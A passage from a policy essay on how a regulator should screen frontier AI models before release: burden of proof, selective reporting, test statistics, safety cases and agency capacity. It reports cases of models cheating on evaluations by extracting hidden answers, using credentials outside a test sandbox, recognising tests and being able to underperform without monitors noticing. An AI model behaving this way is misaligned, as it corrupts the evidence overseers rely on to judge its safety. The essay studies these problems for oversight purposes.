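Henry and Ottaviani also compare an evaluator that fixes its standard in advance with one that can keep asking for more evidence. The second evaluator has a reason to keep asking because it does not pay for the research. The firm expects this and gives up earlier. Both sides do better if the evaluator commits to a somewhat lower standard. This suggests that a regulator should publish its standard before developers begin testing, and should not raise it because a developer is close to meeting it.

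They also find that when research or delay is costly enough, society does best if the developer can make a single take-it-or-leave-it request, which the evaluator accepts once it no longer expects approval to do more harm than good. This seems to favour developers, but it does not support releasing models without evidence. If a dangerous model could cause an enormous loss, the evaluator would still demand a very high chance of safety.

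### Selective reporting

Henry and Ottaviani assume that everyone can see the research. They note that their conclusions also hold if the firm sees the findings first, provided it can verifiably disclose them and the evaluator knows how long the research lasted. But a developer that tests in private can submit only its best results.

Suppose a safe model passes a test 90% of the time and a dangerous one passes 25% of the time. If Heron was equally likely to be safe or dangerous before the test, one pass raises the chance that it is safe to 78%. But if the developer ran five independent versions of the test and submitted one that Heron passed, the chance is only about 57%, because a dangerous model would pass at least one of the five about 76% of the time. A regulator who didn't know about the other four versions would still put the chance at 78%, even though every statement in the file was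 true.

Hiring independent testers does not solve this if the developer chooses which reports to submit. Dranove and Jin describe research on credit ratings in which every agency's estimate is unbiased, but the published ratings are too favourable because sellers shop around and disclose selectively. They also cite work showing that firms forced to disclose one aspect of quality may neglect the others. Similarly, a developer might test a model's hacking ability carefully because the regulator asked about it, and put less effort into testing its abilities in biology.

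The developer controls much of the evidence, whoever bears the burden of proof. If the developer bears it, it has more reason to be selective about what it submits, and if it doesn't, it may submit very little. Wagner argues in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2024) that many corporations have postponed or reduced their legal responsibility by controlling the research on their own products.

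A regulator could require developers to register each test before running it and to report every result, including those from abandoned tests. A dishonest developer could still try tests in secret first and then register only those it expected to pass. But it would have to hide those secret runs from its own staff or trust them to keep quiet.

### Getting information without moving the burden

Compulsory access would let the regulator test Heron with the safeguards removed, read the training records and choose its own tests. Kolt and colleagues point out that aviation regulators can already make sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology. AI testers have weaker rights. CAISI relies on voluntary agreements, and Hatheway writes that developers often deny full access to independent organisations they have no relationship with.

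Access helps most when the evidence already exists, because new tests also take staff and computing power. The law also has to specify what developers must hand over. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to provide "information, reports, or records" on their training of powerful models, but Kolt and colleagues note that it did not state exactly what these had to contain. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

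Penalties for false statements do not cover a developer that leaves a test out of its file. They would if a senior executive had to certify that the file contained every relevant test, because leaving one out would then make the certification false. The fine would also have to be large enough to make hiding a test unprofitable. If hiding one is worth $100 million and the regulator discovers one concealment in ten, the fine would have to exceed $1 billion.

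Whistleblower protection makes discovery more likely. Employees may know that the company left out a test, or that managers cancelled one when the early results looked bad. They can't report results that nobody has, but they can warn the regulator that an obvious test is missing.

Outside verifiers can check the developer's claims, though they may depend on the companies they examine. Even METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, receives computing credits from AI developers, according to Hatheway. Dranove and Jin report that many American motor vehicle departments anonymously test the inspectors who check car emissions, because some inspectors pass failing cars to attract customers. An AI regulator could likewise test verifiers by giving them a model with a dangerous capability the regulator already knew about and seeing which verifiers found it.

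### California's SB 53

California already collects information about frontier models without requiring clearance to release them. SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a report when they release a new model. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk.

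Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects certain employees who report dangers. Large developers can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, a report on implementing the law, that the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims. The aim is to collect evidence for future policy before serious harm happens. They think California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents. Officials also have to decide how detailed the safety frameworks should be and which incident reports need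 attention first.

SB 53 would not give a pre-release screen enough information. A developer can publish its report on the day it releases the model, and incident reports usually come later. The law does not give the state a general right to test models. A $1 million penalty is small compared with what a company might gain by hiding a bad result, although the company could also face bad publicity and lawsuits.

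But the reports could help a future regulator decide which tests to require. A legislature could then set up a screen by requiring developers to file the results before release, giving the regulator access to the model, and referring any developer with an incomplete file. It could still leave the burden of persuasion on the regulator.

Putting that burden on the developer would still have one advantage. The regulator can't ask for a test it hasn't thought of, but a developer that had to persuade the regulator might anticipate its doubts and answer them with evidence nobody had requested. However, if Heron's developer discovered a danger that none of the required tests covered, bearing the burden would encourage it to keep quiet. To get that evidence, the law would have to require developers to report known dangers, which it could do whichever side had to persuade.

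## What model tests can and cannot prove

Even if a developer discloses everything it knows, the evidence may not show whether its model is dangerous. The burden of persuasion decides only such cases, so its importance depends on how often tests can show that a model is safe or dangerous.

### Finding a capability and failing to find one

A test that draws out a dangerous capability shows that the model has it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how experts tested GPT-6 Astra against a well-protected web browser. Astra found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that broke out of the browser's sandbox, the barrier between web pages and the rest of the computer, and ran commands on the machine.

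When a test fails to draw out a capability, the model may lack it, but the model may also have refused to help, or the testers may have given it poor instructions or too little time. In one test, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 two hours to analyse and design RNA sequences. The model did better on almost every measure when it had 24 hours, a larger text allowance and reports from eight earlier attempts. A regulator that saw only the two-hour results would have underestimated the model's ability.

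Positive results need checking too. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that tests whether models can exploit known software flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. New problems can remove most of this kind of doubt, but it is much harder to rule out that testers have missed a capability, because they could always have tried another method.

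It is harder to prove that a model is dangerous in biology than in hacking because nobody can ethically carry out the final demonstration. Anthropic could not check whether the biological designs that Mythos 5 produced would work. A regulator that has to prove danger can therefore expect to succeed more often with cyberattacks than with pathogens, even if the two dangers are equally real.

### What a clean run of tests shows

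Suppose testers ask Heron 300 harmful questions, and its safeguards block a dangerous answer every time. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the safeguards fail with probability *f* on each independent trial, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *f* gives the 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with a clean run. When *f* is small, the bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 clean trials, it is about 1%.

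| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000 attempts, if the true rate equals the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | Almost 100% |
| 300 | 1% | Almost 100% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 | 1% |

A bound of 1 in 100,000 on the failure rate thus takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. A computer could put that many short questions to a model, although grading the answers reliably would be difficult. A study with human volunteers could not include nearly that many trials. A single failure in 300 trials also raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

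Wasil and colleagues also used the figure of 1 in 100,000, but as a limit on the risk of catastrophe, which is different from a failure rate per question. Most dangerous answers would not lead to an epidemic, and a popular model may answer millions of questions. To turn a failure rate per question into a risk of catastrophe, the developer would have to estimate how many people would try to misuse the model and how much its answers would help them, neither of which safeguard tests measure.

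### Attackers and test recognition

The 3/*n* bound assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the requests the model will later receive. Three hundred rewordings of one question provide much less evidence than 300 independent trials. Testers can sample ordinary customers' requests fairly well, but attackers look for inputs that testers missed.

If one phrasing in ten million gets past Heron's safeguards, 300,000 random trials have only about a 3% chance of including it. An attacker who finds it by a cleverer method can reuse and share it. The safeguards' failure rate against that attacker may be close to 100%, however low the bound from random trials.

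Developers therefore test their models against jailbreaks as well as ordinary requests. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. This is a large improvement, but Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, and OpenAI relies on separate classifiers and monitoring to catch those. The tests also provide little evidence about how the model would respond to jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet.

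The assumption also fails if a model recognises a test and behaves differently in real use. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. The model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But it also expressed suspicion that it was being tested more often than earlier Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict. The lower figure may reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests or both, and running more scenarios of the same kind would not show which.

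OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without monitors detecting it. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade the monitors, so this does not show that Astra underperforms of its own accord. But it weakens a developer's argument that a low score must be genuine because its monitors would have caught deliberate underperformance.

### A laboratory trial with novices

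The main doubt about Heron is whether its advice would help an untrained person in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public trial of that question in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people from the Boston area with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and their safety classifiers were off.

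Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a type that does not cause disease. Participants had to work out which materials they needed and could try each task as often as they liked. Staff scored the samples without knowing which group each came from.

The main outcome was finishing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with language models finished them (5.2%), compared with five people without (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

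Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This interval is too wide for a regulator to prove, at the usual 95% confidence level, that the models helped, or for a developer to rule out that they doubled a novice's chance of success. The trial was also too small to give a clear answer on the main outcome, with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

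The same trial could meet a lower standard of proof. Its statistical model gives an 85.5% probability that language models helped at least a little, so a regulator could rely on the trial if it had to show only that some help was more likely than not. That finding would be weak evidence that a language model is dangerous, because the help could be small.

Suppose the law counted a doubling as dangerous. A rough calculation from the interval puts the chance of a doubling at about 1 in 8. If the standard of proof were "more likely than not", the models would go on sale whichever side had the burden of proof. If it were 95%, neither side could prove its case, so whichever side had the burden would lose. The 1 in 8 chance is still far above the 1 in 500 at which a referral was justified in the earlier calculation.

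A larger trial would narrow the interval. Researchers would need roughly 250 to 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. The trial would also take longer than a 30-day screen allows. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026, by which time developers had released newer models. A screen could use such a trial only if the developer had run it beforehand, on a model close to the one it wanted to release.

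Even a larger trial of this design would leave out some things that matter. Hong and colleagues did not make participants obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so a real attempt would be harder. But 40% of those with language models never uploaded an image for the model to examine, and the models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences. More practised users with newer models might get much more help. People with language models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, though they finished the whole sequence no more often. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

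### Three readings for GPT-5.6 Sol

The answer can also depend on how testers score what they see. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) had this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR tries to find a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

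METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. When METR scored cheating as failure, as it normally does, it estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40 hours). Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating raised the estimate to 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes raised it to more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

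If a law referred any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would avoid referral if cheating counted as failure, but not under either of the other scoring methods, even though its behaviour was the same. A developer and a regulator would each have a defensible reason to prefer the method that suited them. The regulator could prevent this dispute by publishing its scoring rule before the tests. The rule would still be somewhat arbitrary, because a model that cheats might also have been able to do the task honestly, and the ability to get round a test could be dangerous.

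METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. This was sensible, and a regulator with a deadline would often have to do the same. But the conclusion depended partly on OpenAI's own evidence, and OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but it also says the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

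METR found the model's obvious cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR would worry more if a future model showed far fewer faults, since the model might have learned to hide them. Clean test results may therefore prove less than the developer thinks.

### Safety cases

A developer can make a stronger argument by combining several kinds of evidence in a safety case, which divides a main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

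Heron's developer might claim that offering the model through an API would not noticeably raise the risk of an epidemic. It could argue that Heron gives novices little practical help, that its safeguards block dangerous requests, and that the company would quickly cut off anyone who got round them.

The strength of the argument depends on how these claims fit together. Suppose each of the three has a 10% chance of being false, independently of the others. The argument has a 0.1% chance of failing if any one true claim is enough to keep the risk acceptable, but about a 27% chance if all three must be true. Independence is hard to establish. If Heron is much more capable than its developer thinks, it may both give novices more help and be better at evading the company's monitoring.

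Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains a real argument of this type about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The argument has eight main claims, some with subclaims. It calls one kind of severe, unknown misalignment "very unlikely" and says that models are "unlikely" to have strong abilities to act covertly. A regulator could not easily compare these words with a limit of 1 in 100,000. The report also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. By 1 September, Anthropic had raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

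OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). OpenAI sees full safety cases as a goal to work towards, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Requiring a finished safety case at the screen would therefore come close to the ban that opponents of putting the burden of proof on developers fear. Checking a safety case also takes time, so that work belongs mainly in full review.

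### When developers cannot rule out danger

Developers face the same uncertainty when they apply their own safety policies. Anthropic and OpenAI have both at times taken precautions when they could not rule out a dangerous capability. In an early example, Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports that the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give significant help with weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic therefore released the model under stricter safeguards, which it calls ASL-3.

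In August 2026, after a few days of preliminary evaluations, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, as its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI tightened its security and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

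On 1 September, after more tests, including the attack on the browser, OpenAI announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. It judged that the safeguards had reduced the risk enough to release the model, and began the release two days later, limiting the most advanced cyber capabilities to selected users.

A regulator could divide the work between a screen and a full review in much the same way. OpenAI needed only a few days to find a serious reason for doubt, but more than three weeks to resolve it. If the company had needed to prove on 7 August that Astra was more likely than not at the Critical level, it might have failed. However, OpenAI made every decision itself, and nobody outside the company had to agree that the safeguards were good enough.

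Anthropic's biological and chemical thresholds show how much can depend on whether doubt counts for or against a finding that a model is dangerous. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. In June 2026, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, and would have done so by default "without compelling evidence to the contrary". A model reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than with earlier models.

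The evidence on CB-2 was mixed. In one exercise, six teams, each made up of a biologist and an expert in language models, planned how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist did better than all three teams with one. The teams had 16 hours for work that graders estimated would normally take 40 to 95 working days. But six teams are a very small sample. In a separate exercise on catastrophic scenarios, every plan had critical gaps. Mythos 5 also rarely produced new ideas, and it often recovered badly from its mistakes.

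If Anthropic had applied the default it used for CB-1, the same evidence would probably have put Mythos 5 over the CB-2 threshold. Although it judged the model to be below that threshold, Anthropic added safeguards that restrict advanced biology research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 again treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 also fell short of CB-2, but asks what higher score would have crossed the threshold. Without an answer, outsiders can't easily check how Anthropic applies its own standard.

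### A standard for a quick screen

The regulator can sometimes prove that a model is dangerous at hacking, but neither side can currently prove much about how far a model would help someone start an epidemic. If a screen required 95% confidence about biological risk, the results for most of the strongest new models would probably be inconclusive, and whichever side bore the burden of proof would nearly always lose. A "more likely than not" standard would settle more cases, but it would allow the release of models whose chance of being dangerous is well above the level that justifies referral.

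By contrast, a "cannot rule out" rule, taken literally, would refer almost every frontier model for a longer examination, because testers can always have missed something. Anthropic already treats many of its models as CB-1. The rule works better for deciding when a developer should take precautions than for choosing which models to refer.

The most realistic standard for a quick screen is "serious doubts", provided the law requires a specific reason. That reason could be a test score above a published threshold, a clear gain over models that have passed full review, or signs that the model had recognised an important test as a test. The general possibility that tests miss things would not be enough. Astra would have gone to full review on the evidence that OpenAI had on 7 August, and so would Heron, but a minor update with unchanged test results would not.

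The regulator should compare each new model with one that has passed full review, because small improvements add up. If ten successive models each scored 10% higher than the one before, no single step would look alarming, but the tenth would score about 2.6 times as high as the model before the first.

Even with this precaution, the screen would clear some dangerous models whose tests gave no specific cause for doubt. To avoid this entirely, it would have to refer every model above the size threshold, and it could still miss dangerous models below that size.

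## How the burden changes which models are referred

If the developer bears the burden of persuasion, inconclusive cases go to full review, which catches more dangerous models but also delays more safe ones. The numbers depend on which models developers submit, how good full review is and how developers respond to the rule. There are no figures for this from a working screen, so this section uses an invented example.

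### An invented year of 210 models

Suppose developers submit 210 models to a screen in one year, and 10 of them are dangerous. The table shows what the files suggest about them. All the numbers are invented.

| What the evidence shows | Dangerous models | Safe models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Neither (inconclusive) | 5 | 90 | 95 |
| Safety | 1 | 100 | 101 |
| Total | 10 | 200 | 210 |

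If the regulator must show danger, it can refer only the 14 models in the top row. It misses 6 dangerous models, 5 with inconclusive files and 1 whose file wrongly suggests safety. If the developer must show safety, the regulator also refers the 95 inconclusive models, for a total of 109, and misses only 1 dangerous model.

The two burdens lead to different outcomes only in the 95 inconclusive cases. Moving the burden to the developer sends 5 more dangerous models to full review, but also 90 more safe ones, or 18 for each dangerous one. Half of all safe models then have to wait, compared with 1 in 20 when the regulator bears the burden.

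Only 4 of the 14 models in the top row are dangerous, so the standard of proof must be lower than "more likely than not", and is closer to "serious doubts". A regulator that had to meet the higher standard would refer fewer models and miss more dangerous ones.

The example assumes that the same models arrive with the same files under either burden. It also assumes that full review catches 80% of the dangerous models that reach it and eventually clears every safe one, with enough staff to do both for any number of referrals. Finally, it assumes that every dangerous model would do the same amount of harm and that every delay to a safe one causes the same loss. Probably none of these assumptions is exactly true, and relaxing some of them changes which burden works better.

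### When the extra referrals pay

Let *C* be the cost of holding back a safe model for full review, and *L* the loss from releasing a dangerous one. Full review would catch 80% of the 5 dangerous models with inconclusive files, or 4 on average. Referring all 95 therefore prevents a loss of 4*L* and costs 90*C*. It pays if 4*L* is greater than 90*C*, which means that *L* must be more than 22.5 times *C*. (The earlier formula, *C*/(*qL*), charged the cost of referral to dangerous models too. Doing so here would raise the figure to 23.75.)

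The same calculation works for the other two rows. Referring the 14 models whose files show danger is worthwhile if *L* is more than about 3.1 times *C*, and referring the 101 whose files suggest safety is worthwhile only if *L* is more than 125 times *C*. In this example, putting the burden on the regulator gives the best result when the ratio of *L* to *C* is between 3.1 and 22.5, and putting it on the developer does when the ratio is between 22.5 and 125. Above 125, the regulator should refer every model and drop the screen.

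In the earlier illustration, *L* was 1,000 times *C*, far above 125. If rivals would soon release equally dangerous models, so that stopping this one prevented only a tenth of the loss, the effective ratio would be 100, which is in the range where the developer's burden does best.

Suppose delaying a safe model costs society $100 million, the figure used earlier for the loss to Heron's developer. A dangerous release would have to cause an average loss of more than $2.25 billion to exceed the threshold. Many dangerous models might never lead to a disaster, because nobody misuses them. If one in ten did, those disasters would have to cost an average of more than $22.5 billion each. A serious epidemic could easily cost that much, but a cyberattack that just reached the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold would not.

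The 5 dangerous models with inconclusive files may also be more dangerous than average. They would probably include more of the biological dangers, which are harder to prove than cyber ones. This would favour putting the burden of proof on the developer.

However, the threshold depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows. If only 1 of the 95 inconclusive models were dangerous, the threshold would rise from 22.5 to about 118, and if 10 were, it would fall to about 11. People who disagree about the burden may simply have different guesses about how many inconclusive models are dangerous.

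### What a full review can change

Louis Kaplow's *Multistage Adjudication* (2013) gives a more general rule for proceedings with several stages. It mostly analyses lawsuits, but also discusses licences, drug approvals and mergers. Suppose a regulator would allow an activity if it had to decide now. The regulator should continue to the next stage if the expected gain from stopping harmful activities there exceeds the loss from mistakenly prohibiting harmless ones plus the cost of the stage itself.

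The threshold of 22.5 leaves out the cost of wrongly blocking safe models. Suppose full review wrongly blocked 5% of the safe models it examined, and a block cost 20 times as much as a delay. It would then block an average of 4.5 of the 90 safe models with inconclusive files, at a cost of 90*C*. This would double the total cost and raise the threshold to 45.

Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Multistage Adjudication*, concludes that the best rule for an early stage differs in kind from the best rule for the final one, because a further stage is valuable only if it may change the decision. A regulator deciding whether to ban a model needs to know how dangerous it is, but one deciding whether to refer it to full review also needs to know how much that review could find out.

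Suppose two models each have a 5% chance of being dangerous. Full review would catch the first model's danger 80% of the time, but the second's only 10% of the time, because nobody has a good test for it. Referring the first model is worthwhile if *L* is more than about 24 times *C* (19 divided by 0.8), while referring the second is worthwhile only if *L* is more than 190 times *C*. A burden of persuasion gives the same result for both models because their files leave equal doubt about whether they are dangerous.

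Following Kaplow's rule strictly could mean releasing models because nobody knows how to test them. That seems perverse, but the rule is less so if full review can also reduce a danger without confirming it. A reviewer who could not tell whether Heron would help novices might still require stronger safeguards before its release. The value of the referral would then include the harm those safeguards prevented.

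Mistakes at full review also affect how many models the screen should refer. If full review bans models too readily, the screen should refer fewer, because more of the safe ones it refers will be banned. A lax full review does not necessarily call for more referrals. Kaplow finds the same for lawsuits, and the arithmetic here shows why. If full review caught only 20% of dangerous models, referring the inconclusive cases would prevent a loss of only *L*, and *L* would have to be more than 90 times *C* to justify it.

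### Too many models for the reviewers

A shortage of reviewers could make full review lax even if its standards were high. Under the regulator's burden, thorough reviews of 14 models catch 80% of the 4 dangerous ones, or 3.2 on average. Under the developer's burden, the reviewers have 9 dangerous models to find among 109. If they catch less than about 36% of these 9, the developer's burden delays 90 more safe models than the regulator's and still catches fewer dangerous ones.

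Suppose the agency has enough staff for 30 thorough reviews a year. If they divided their time equally among 109 models, each model would get about 28% of a thorough review. If the detection rate fell in proportion, to 22%, reviewers would catch 2 dangerous models. The rate might fall less, because reviewers would presumably run the most useful tests first. If they still caught 40% of dangerous models, they would find 3.6, slightly more than under the regulator's burden.

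The agency could instead keep its reviews thorough and let the other models wait. It would need more than three and a half years to finish one year's referrals, while another 109 arrived every year. Under a hold default, referring a safe model would delay its release longer as the queue grew. Under a release default such as OpenAI's deadline clause, models would go on sale before anyone had reviewed them properly.

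The 30 reviews would be better spent on all 14 models whose files show danger and 16 others chosen at random from the 95 inconclusive cases. Those 16 would include 0.84 dangerous models on average. Full review would catch about 0.67 of them, bringing the total number of dangerous models caught to about 3.9.

| How the agency uses its reviewers | Models reviewed | Dangerous models caught, on average |
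|---|---|---|
| Thorough reviews under the regulator's burden | 14 | 3.2 |
| Developer's burden, with detection down to 22% | 109 | 2.0 |
| Developer's burden, with detection down to 40% | 109 | 3.6 |
| Thorough reviews of the 14 and 16 random inconclusive cases | 30 | 3.9 |
| Developer's burden, with enough staff for thorough reviews | 109 | 7.2 |

Random referral does not reduce the number of models that must be referred to catch each dangerous one. The 16 models chosen at random have the same mix of safe and dangerous as the other inconclusive cases, so referring them is still worthwhile only if *L* is more than 22.5 times *C*. Its advantage is that it uses the reviewers fully without overloading them.

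Random referral would also leave officials less room for favouritism, because they could not choose which doubtful models to refer. Every developer with an inconclusive file would face about a 1 in 6 chance of full review, however well it knew the officials. The reviews would also show whether many of the inconclusive models were dangerous, which officials might never learn if they released them all. But this would take time, because there is roughly an even chance that a year's 16 random reviews would find no dangerous models.

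The agency might do better by referring the most worrying of the inconclusive files. If its 16 choices included 2 dangerous models, it would catch 4.8 in total. But developers might learn what made a file look worrying and avoid it. A sensible agency would probably choose most of the 16 by judgement and the rest at random. The law would have to allow these referrals explicitly, because an agency that must show danger for every referral could not make them.

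### CAISI's capacity

CAISI, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is the body most likely to run an American screen. It is small, with a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* gives the same figure for fiscal 2026 and each of the two previous years. Sexton gives a higher figure of $15 million.

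Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a different estimate of the gap with Britain, putting the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) at almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. It also notes that the developers' published documents on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. This suggests that CAISI finds less, but the administration had stopped it from publishing its own assessments in June, so some of its findings may not be public.

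If CAISI spent its whole $10 million on the example's full reviews, it would have about $710,000 for each of 14 models, but only $92,000 for each of 109. It also has to pay for research and other work. But developers might submit far fewer than 210 models a year to a real screen, since few companies build frontier models. If they submitted 42 in the same proportions, the developer's burden would produce about 22 referrals, and an agency that can do 30 thorough reviews could handle them.

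Congress may give CAISI more money. A House bill, H.R. 9363, would provide $20 million a year, but its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million. A budget of $100 million would be about $920,000 for each of the 109 referrals. But hiring may take longer than raising the budget. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Obernolte at a July hearing that the experts who can test models could easily earn more in the private sector.

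The centre has also had trouble keeping its leaders. The administration hired a director in April and removed him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. In early November, the head of the centre's parent institute was still its acting director. In October, the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. ABC News reports that some people think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding, while others worry that politics could influence its findings.

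Finding a danger also does little good if nobody acts on it. CAISI appears to have tested Fable 5 a few days before the government's restrictions took it offline, but Transformer reports that CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little influence on that decision. No one in the federal government or at the developers has a legal duty to follow CAISI's advice, and more staff would not change that. If CAISI caught 80% of dangerous models and officials acted on its warnings half the time, full review would stop only 40% of them, and the threshold for referring the inconclusive cases would double from 22.5 to 45.

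Developers could help pay for reviews. Since a 1992 law, American drug companies have paid a fee with each new drug application. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) gives the amount for fiscal 2004 as $573,500. The same fee for 109 AI models would raise about $62 million. The FDA agreed to use the drug fees to hire 600 examiners and speed up its decisions, and review times fell. At the time, it estimated that a company might earn an average of $10 million from each extra month on the market, so a fee that shortened the wait by even a few days could pay for itself. A large AI developer might also find a faster review worth the fee, though a startup might need an exemption.

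### When developers shape the file

So far, the files have been the same under both burdens. But a developer that knows the rule can change what the regulator sees, and the change that helps the developer most depends on who has the burden of proof.

When the regulator bears the burden of proof, developers can avoid referral by hiding evidence of danger. Suppose the developers of 2 of the 4 models whose files would show danger conceal their worst results. Those files become inconclusive, the screen releases both models, and the number of dangerous models it misses rises from 6 to 8. When the developer bears the burden, the same concealment doesn't prevent referral, because the screen also refers models with inconclusive files.

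Selective reporting or a friendly verifier helps a developer more when the developer must show that its model is safe. If these make 2 of the 5 dangerous models with inconclusive files look safe, screening under the developer's burden misses 3 dangerous models instead of 1. Screening under the regulator's burden would have missed those 2 anyway.

| What developers do | Dangerous models missed if the regulator must show danger | Dangerous models missed if the developer must show safety |
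|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 6 | 1 |
| Hide 2 findings of danger | 8 | 1 |
| Make 2 inconclusive dangerous models look safe | 6 | 3 |
| Do both | 8 | 3 |

If developers use both tricks equally often, the gap between the burdens stays at 5 dangerous models, and the threshold stays at 22.5. The developer's burden would lose all its advantage only if developers could make all 5 dangerous models with inconclusive files look safe. Hiding a result may be easier than inventing convincing evidence of safety, in which case the tricks would help more dangerous models avoid full review under the regulator's burden than under the developer's. If developers hid those 2 findings but invented no evidence, moving the burden to the developer would send 7 more dangerous models to full review, and the threshold would fall to about 16.

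Developers of safe models may also respond by running more tests to avoid a referral. Suppose they show that half of the 90 safe models with inconclusive files are safe. The developer's burden would then lead to 64 referrals instead of 109 and still miss only 1 dangerous model. Ignoring the cost of the tests, the extra referrals would be worthwhile if *L* were more than about 11 times *C*. This is probably the best argument for the developer's burden, but it depends on tests that can reassure the regulator.

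A burden on the regulator may not similarly make it investigate harder before referring a model. Kaplow doubts that using the burden this way in lawsuits makes sense when the defendant holds most of the information. It may cost an investigator far more to find the evidence independently than to demand it from the defendant, and he points out that government agencies can often demand information with little prior evidence of wrongdoing. A regulator with a 30-day deadline would have even less reason to reconstruct tests that the developer had already run.

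Kaplow also gives a reason to require some early justification: officials who target political opponents or want publicity can do great damage with a case they later drop. Repeated referrals could similarly damage a company even if full review cleared all its models.

### Models that never reach the screen

The burden can also change which models developers submit. Carpenter and Ting study this with a mathematical model of a firm that wants a regulator to approve its product. The firm knows more about the product's quality than the regulator does, but neither is certain of it. The firm can run up to two tests, whose results the regulator also sees. At each step, the firm decides whether to test, submit the product or give up. The regulator has a higher standard than the firm, which may be content with a mediocre product that sells.

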